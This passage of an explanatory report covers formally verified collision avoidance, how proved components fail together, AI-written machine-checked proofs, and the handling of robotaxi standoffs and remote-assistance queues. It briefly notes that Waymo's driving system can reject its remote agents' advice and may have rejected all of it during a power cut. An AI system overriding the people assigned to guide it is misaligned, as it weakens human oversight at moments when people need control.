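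Gadia and colleagues then put the repair into RTEMS itself. Their result covers three tasks on one processor, where each task releases its locks in the reverse of the order it took them. It rules out the inversion in that setting but does not measure how long a task can wait.

### Safe regions for aircraft advisories

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, chooses its advisories from a table of scores with more than 38 million points. That is too many to prove safe one at a time, so *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) proves a general formula for safety and compares the table with it by computer.

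For each advisory, the formula describes a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which the aircraft avoids a near mid-air collision if its pilot follows the advisory. If an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at speed *v* and its pilot responds at once with acceleration *a*, the aircraft gains at least ½*at*² feet in *t* seconds until it reaches *v*, and at least *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*) feet from then on. The other aircraft is in the safe region if it is always more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path.

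For a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, *v* is 25 feet per second and *a* is a quarter of *g*, so the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and closing at 800 knots, the gap shrinks by about 7,500 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe if they start more than about 8,000 feet apart.

The comparison identified parts of the table that were provably safe and others where following the advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision. Jeannin and colleagues passed these counterexamples to the ACAS X developers. Not every counterexample is a real danger, because under the proof an advisory counts as unsafe if following it forever would be unsafe, even if ACAS X would correct it in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to advisories that a later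 one can make safe.

The 2015 proof assumes that sensors give exact positions and speeds, and that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, or 3 if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on at constant speed, so it does not cover an aircraft whose own collision avoidance system tells it to climb. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to coordinate with other aircraft. It therefore supports each advisory as a manoeuvre, but provides no evidence about the rule that decides which aircraft's choice stands.

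In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) no longer assume that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre independently, within limits on acceleration. They prove that, from suitable starting positions, the first aircraft always has a safe manoeuvre, whatever the other does within those limits. The limits are essential because no strategy is guaranteed to escape a strictly more agile aircraft. This proof does not show whether the ACAS X table selects the safe manoeuvre.

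In earlier work on TCAS, Anderson, Beame and colleagues translated part of the TCAS II requirements into a form that a model checker could search (*Model Checking Large Software Specifications*). Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch (1999), in *High-Level Modeling and Analysis of TCAS*, argued that simulation alone could not verify such a complicated system and modelled the aircraft, sensors and pilots along with the software. Their model also includes the messages between aircraft, as Karlsson (2001) outlines in *High-Level Modelling and Analysis of TCAS*. MIT CSAIL describes the project's aim as proving that TCAS guarantees an adequate separation "under certain assumptions". Those assumptions matter because a proof that assumed crews obey advisories would have missed the flaw in TCAS's reversal logic, which caused harm when a crew disobeyed one.

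### Why proved parts can fail together

A proof about one component usually assumes that its surroundings behave in a certain way. Suppose one proof shows that A's monitor is safe if messages arrive within half a second, and another shows that the radio delivers them in that time if no more than 20 robots transmit at once. When the aisle gets busy, the arbitration software resends unanswered requests, and 30 robots transmit at once. Both proofs are still correct, but the second no longer guarantees delivery within half a second, so the first no longer guarantees that the monitor is safe.

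Assumptions can also be circular. One proof might show that A eventually clears the west entrance if B eventually clears the east exit, and another that B clears the exit if A clears the entrance. Both statements are true even if neither robot ever moves, so together they don't prove that either will. Safety proofs can often avoid this circularity by reasoning one time step at a time, as Cai and colleagues do for their cars, because each car relies only on what the others have already done. A progress proof needs a quantity that keeps decreasing, such as the number of robots still ahead of C.

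Goodloe (2016), in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, raises the problem for several monitors on one aircraft, each of which may trigger its own steering procedure. Engineers have to verify that these procedures do not interact dangerously. Goodloe's group at NASA had no general theory for proving this and relied on design precautions, such as running monitors in separate partitions of the computer. For distributed systems, Brat and Pai recommend monitoring that spans the entire system. A warehouse needs at least one model that includes all the monitors, the arbitration rule and the radio, even if each is simplified.

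### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see how the system responds. The designer can start in the model by including a lost message as a possible step, which the model checker then tries at every moment. Tests on real robots should follow, because the model leaves out most of the hardware.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
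| Lost, late or repeated messages | Drop each kind of message in turn, and deliver an old answer twice | Waits may grow, but two robots never enter together |
| Unequal clocks | Set one clock a minute slow, and turn another back while its robot is waiting | The order may change, but every robot still gets a turn |
| Duplicate identities | Give B and C the same number and make them ask at the same moment | Neither enters until an operator corrects the number |
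| An agent that ignores the rule | Drive one robot into the aisle without a request | The others stop before they reach it |

Duplicate identities are easy to overlook because the proof usually assumes that numbers are unique. If B and C have equal time stamps and equal numbers, neither request is older, so each answers the other and both drive in. A may also mistake one robot's answer for the other's.

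The designer has to specify how badly an agent that ignores the rule may behave. The other robots can stop in time for an intruder moving at 2 metres per second, but perhaps not for one moving at 5. Cleaveland and colleagues limit acceleration in their game for the same reason.

A faulty transmitter may also send different ranks to different robots, or two receivers may interpret one broadcast differently. Either is called a Byzantine fault. In one case study that Goodloe describes, monitors with redundant sensors exchanged their readings and took a majority vote, which let them tolerate one such fault. The team tested this with injected faults and in flight.

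### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, machine-checked proofs took too much work for most projects. Gadia and colleagues cite an operating system kernel whose 10,000 lines of C needed about 480,000 lines of proof, written over ten years. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the first ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and derives the formula for the safe region automatically.

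Language models have reduced the work of formal verification much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from 239 existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that each test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs during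 the work.

Nobody has to read those lines to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The result carries over best to the code of a single monitor. Each proof covers a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, so it doesn't address competing agents. The property was also easy to choose, since the tests already defined what counts as a failure. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case closer to arbitration, in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 model an agent-building toolkit in the proof language Lean, and partly in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for errors that depend on the order of parallel steps.

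Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, conclude that the hard part is now writing the specification, building the model and choosing the assumptions. Similarly, Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that in a project to formalize a research paper, the definitions and theorem statements, which people had to audit line by line, took more human effort than the proofs.

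An AI system could quickly prove that rotation gives every robot a turn in the aisle if each robot that enters eventually leaves. That proof would be valid, but it would not cover the case where C's wheel jams in the aisle and A is left waiting. Someone who knows the warehouse has to judge how often wheels jam, how late messages can be and whether another company's robots will follow the rule.

A valid proof can be vacuous when its assumptions contradict each other. If one assumption is that messages take at least half a second and another is that they take at most a fifth of a second, no run of the model satisfies both, and every property holds trivially. A simple precaution is to run the checker on the claim that no robot ever enters the aisle. It should reject the claim and produce a counterexample in which a robot enters.

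The monitors can also check the proof's assumptions while the robots are in service, as Goodloe recommends. Each robot can measure its own braking and message delay, and slow down or stay out of the aisle when either is worse than the proof allows. A timer can report a robot that has been in the aisle for more than 30 seconds, but someone still has to remove it.

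## Standoffs between robotaxis and how operators break them

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Cars from competing companies now meet on the same streets with no set priority between them, and some have blocked one another. Most of the evidence comes from passengers and bystanders, whose videos and photographs show where the cars stood but rarely show why they stopped.

### Four reported standoffs

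In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab came face to face on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. Herger (2026) published a video taken by pedestrians in *First Robotaxi Triell*. Cars were parked along both sides of the street, according to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The report also cites the person filming, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room and came forward again, without clearing the way.

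The video is good evidence that the three cars blocked one another. The account of which cars moved comes secondhand from one witness, and neither report includes a company statement. If the witness is right, the Cybercab was in a livelock rather than a deadlock, because it kept moving without making progress.

On 3 November, Chase Dowling, a Cybercab passenger in Austin, posted photographs of another standoff, which Alvarez (2026) reported the next day in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. One shows a Waymo stopped head-on in front of the Cybercab, and another shows a second Waymo right behind the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that the first Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. The photographs are good evidence of where the cars stood, but Dowling's account is the only evidence of the wrong turn. The report does not cover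 how long the cars stood there or how they got free.

In May 2026, a driver sat behind two stationary Waymos through ten green lights and then called 911, according to Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*. The headline gives the wait as 50 minutes, but the driver's video is only 91 seconds long and cannot confirm that. The cars may not have been in a standoff, since the video doesn't establish that either was waiting for the other. A software fault, a lost connection or an unanswered request for help would look the same from behind.

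The best-supported case involved three Waymos on a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. In a bystander's video described in KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), two of them appear to have touched and the third is stopped facing them. A second clip shows a Waymo employee at the scene. The street cleared once one car backed out of the way (Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*), and Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity (IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*). Cars with the same manufacturer and operator can therefore block one another too. But the first two may have stopped because they had collided, not because of a conflict over which should go first.

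The public does not know which onboard layer kept each car from moving in any of the four cases. The route planner may have found no path, the safety monitor may have rejected every path the planner proposed, or the car may have been waiting for a remote worker's answer. Only the companies' logs could show which of these happened, and each problem would need a different fix.

### Stoppages that no ranking would fix

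Robotaxis can stop in a long line without being in a standoff with one another. In November 2026, 23 Waymos queued behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing it, according to Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*. The cars were all waiting for the van, so ranking them against one another would not have cleared the queue.

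A car with a flat battery cannot yield, even if a priority scheme requires it to. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymos ran out of charge and stopped in the road in San Francisco's holiday traffic over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Employees and the fire department took several hours to clear them.

The largest stoppage began with a power cut on 20 December 2025, which darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in these requests created a backlog.

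According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities commission, traffic signals started failing at about noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests to agents began to far exceed their usual volume. The cars wait until an agent answers, so some stood still at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

Between noon and 11 PM, the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of them, the car then drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

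City officials described how the stalled Waymos affected emergency crews at a hearing in March 2026. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Both accounts also refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. Waymo had only 829 cars in the affected area that day.

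### A human arbiter has a queue

Remote workers are a natural choice to settle conflicts that cars cannot settle themselves. But each worker can attend to only so many cars, so cars may have to queue for help, just as the online shop's rollback was held up waiting for its reviewer. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). That is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

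Suppose ten agents serve a city and each request takes one minute on average, so they can handle ten requests a minute. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, the Erlang C formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before an agent responds.

| Requests per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 40 seconds |
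| 9.5 | 1 minute 39 seconds |

The wait keeps growing for as long as requests exceed ten a minute. If requests jump to 14 a minute and the operator suspends the service 55 minutes later, the queue grows by 14 − 10 = 4 requests a minute and reaches 220. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 220/10 = 22 minutes. If requests then fall to 4 a minute, the queue shrinks by 6 a minute and takes about 37 minutes to clear.

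These rates are invented because the companies keep the real ones private. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). The example also leaves out two effects. A waiting car may send no further requests, which limits the queue, but only because more of the fleet is standing still. A stopped car can also block others, which may then ask for help.

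Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer such requests. In the example, an alert after 10 minutes would come when the queue had reached 40 requests, a 4-minute wait. If marking the region then halved new requests to 7 a minute, the queue would clear in about 13 minutes.

Operators should also rank requests by urgency, so that a car blocking an ambulance does not wait 22 minutes behind cars at quiet junctions. With ten agents, one becomes free every 6 seconds on average, so an agent can answer the request at the head of the queue almost at once. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a kind of triage system for operational issues, but Waymo has not explained how it ranks them.

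Ranking each car separately is not enough. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, so agents may have had to free particular cars first. Suppose the car in an ambulance's way is third in a line, and the two in front are also waiting for answers. Their requests have to inherit its urgency, because the third car can't move until they do.

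### What traffic law settles and what it leaves open

Airliners can resolve a conflict because their collision avoidance units follow one standard and exchange messages, but robotaxi companies developed their systems separately. 凤凰网 notes that each car decides using its own sensors and software, and that cars from different companies cannot negotiate who goes first. A company also gains little by building a communication channel or priority ranking until its rivals adopt the same one.

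Under traffic law, signals, signs and lane markings determine who goes first at most junctions, and everyone has to make way for emergency vehicles. But when two drivers meet where parked cars leave one lane for both directions, the law often has no rule for which of them must reverse. People settle this with a wave or a nod. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* makes this point about driving in general.

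Even a clear rule may only establish who is at fault. If Dowling's account is right, the Waymo facing the Cybercab should not have been in that lane, but the Cybercab was still blocked by cars in front and behind.

Two robotaxis might not need a radio link to follow a shared rule. For example, the companies could agree that the car with the lower licence plate number reverses if the road behind it is clear. Each car's cameras can read the other's plate, so both cars would get the same answer about which should reverse. The rule could still fail if a plate is dirty or another car is behind the one that should reverse, and human drivers would not follow it.

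### What regulators asked for in 2026

Regulators have concentrated on emergency vehicles. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, as the company and emergency officials confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. A bystander's video shows it inching forward but still in the way until an officer got in and drove it off (CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). In late May another Waymo partly blocked a route that fire trucks were using in Dallas, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

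California adopted new rules in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of the message.
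- Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation.
- Companies must report data on immobilized vehicles.

The closure rule gives emergency crews absolute priority, enforced through the operator. It still depends on each car having a way out, because a boxed-in car can't move even if the company sends the order within two minutes.

Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin officials could not impose a precedence rule on the three companies. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that new state rules would not take effect until May.

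In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The letter named no company. NHTSA (2026) rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and called meetings for that month to hear the companies' solutions. The agency has also started work on performance standards for driverless cars and on safety guidance (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*).

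In November Waymo recalled its cars for a software update because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan reports that California had already banned them from freeways that month. The problem at junctions was also a priority failure, though between a car and a person, because a police officer's gesture outranks a green light.

Neither California's announcement nor NHTSA's letter calls for a precedence rule or a communication channel between robotaxis. Until either exists, each operator needs its own procedure for standoffs.

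### Detecting a standoff

A car should suspect a standoff when three conditions hold:

1. It has made almost no net progress for some time, say 20 seconds.
2. Another vehicle is in its way, and it appears to be in that vehicle's way.
3. Nothing else explains the stop, such as a red light, a pedestrian or a queue ahead.

Net progress is a better test than speed, because a detector that looked only for stationary cars would have missed the October standoff, in which the Cybercab reportedly kept moving back and forth. The second condition is harder to check unless the cars can communicate, because otherwise one car can only infer what the other is waiting for.

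A short time limit for declaring a standoff causes false alarms, and a car that reverses out of an ordinary queue creates a new hazard, but a long limit leaves the street blocked. California's two-minute definition of a stoppage suits reporting, but two minutes is too long to wait if an ambulance is behind the car. When the detector recognizes an emergency vehicle, it should skip the time limit and immediately start an escape or call a person.

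### Breaking it

The simplest remedy is for each car to wait a random time and then back off, unless it detects that the other already has. Suppose two cars each pick a delay between 0 and 10 seconds, and a car needs 2 seconds to notice that the other has moved. The chance that their delays differ by more than 2 seconds is (1 − 2/10)², or 64 per cent. The chance that at least one of three attempts works is 1 − 0.36³, or about 95 per cent. With three cars, the chance that one moves more than 2 seconds before the others is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, per attempt.

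Random delays do not guarantee a maximum wait, and they help only if the cars choose their delays independently. A company could also make its cars go first every time by programming them never to back off.

Before a car reverses, its monitor has to check for cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles behind it. The car should then back into a gap that leaves the other car room to pass, and wait there until it has passed. If the car backs up two metres and then returns, it has only started a livelock. A car with another vehicle right behind it cannot reverse until that vehicle moves.

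If the first attempts fail, the car should ask a person. The person may be slow to answer and may be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The monitor should therefore keep checking every movement after the person has decided who yields.

The opposite problem occurs when a car rejects advice. Waymo's driving system can reject advice from its remote agents, and Smith raises the possibility that the system rejected all the available advice during the power cut. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based event response team could move a stopped car. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. If remote help fails,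 someone has to go to the car, so the operator needs staff nearby.

When the cars belong to different companies, asking a person may repeat the standoff. Human agents at Waymo and Tesla each advise their own company's cars, so both may decide to wait, or both may decide to go. The companies could give their agents a direct line to each other and agree in advance which agent decides, for example the one whose car stopped first. They would need shared timestamps to apply that rule when the cars stopped at nearly the same time.

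### Recording who yielded

After each standoff, the operator should log when and where it happened, which vehicles were involved, what the planner proposed and what the monitor blocked. The log should also include every request for help, when it was answered, which car yielded and which rule or person made it yield. Waymo told the utilities commission that it cannot always be certain a car needed the remote help it received unless an expert reviews each stop. A log of the monitor's decisions would make that review easier.

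Each company's log covers only its own car's decisions and sensor data. To reconstruct the October standoff, an investigator would need all three logs and a way to align their clocks. The logs contain images of passers-by and may be evidence in a dispute about fault, so companies have reasons not to share them. An independent body could collect the few fields needed to compare standoffs and leave the video with the companies.

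The operator should then look for starvation, meaning cars, routes or companies that lose repeatedly. Individual robotaxis may rarely meet the same opponent twice, so starvation is easier to find by group. Suppose one company's cars yield in 16 of 20 standoffs with a rival's. If each side were equally likely to yield, the chance of that company's cars yielding 16 or more times would be about 0.6 per cent. The operator should also check the longest waits, because one passenger could wait half an hour even if both companies yield equally often.

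One company's cars may back up more often because they more often have room to reverse, so a lopsided count does not prove that the rule is unfair. If the losing company makes its cars edge forward for longer before yielding, they will win more standoffs at first, but the rival can make the same change, and then neither car backs up.
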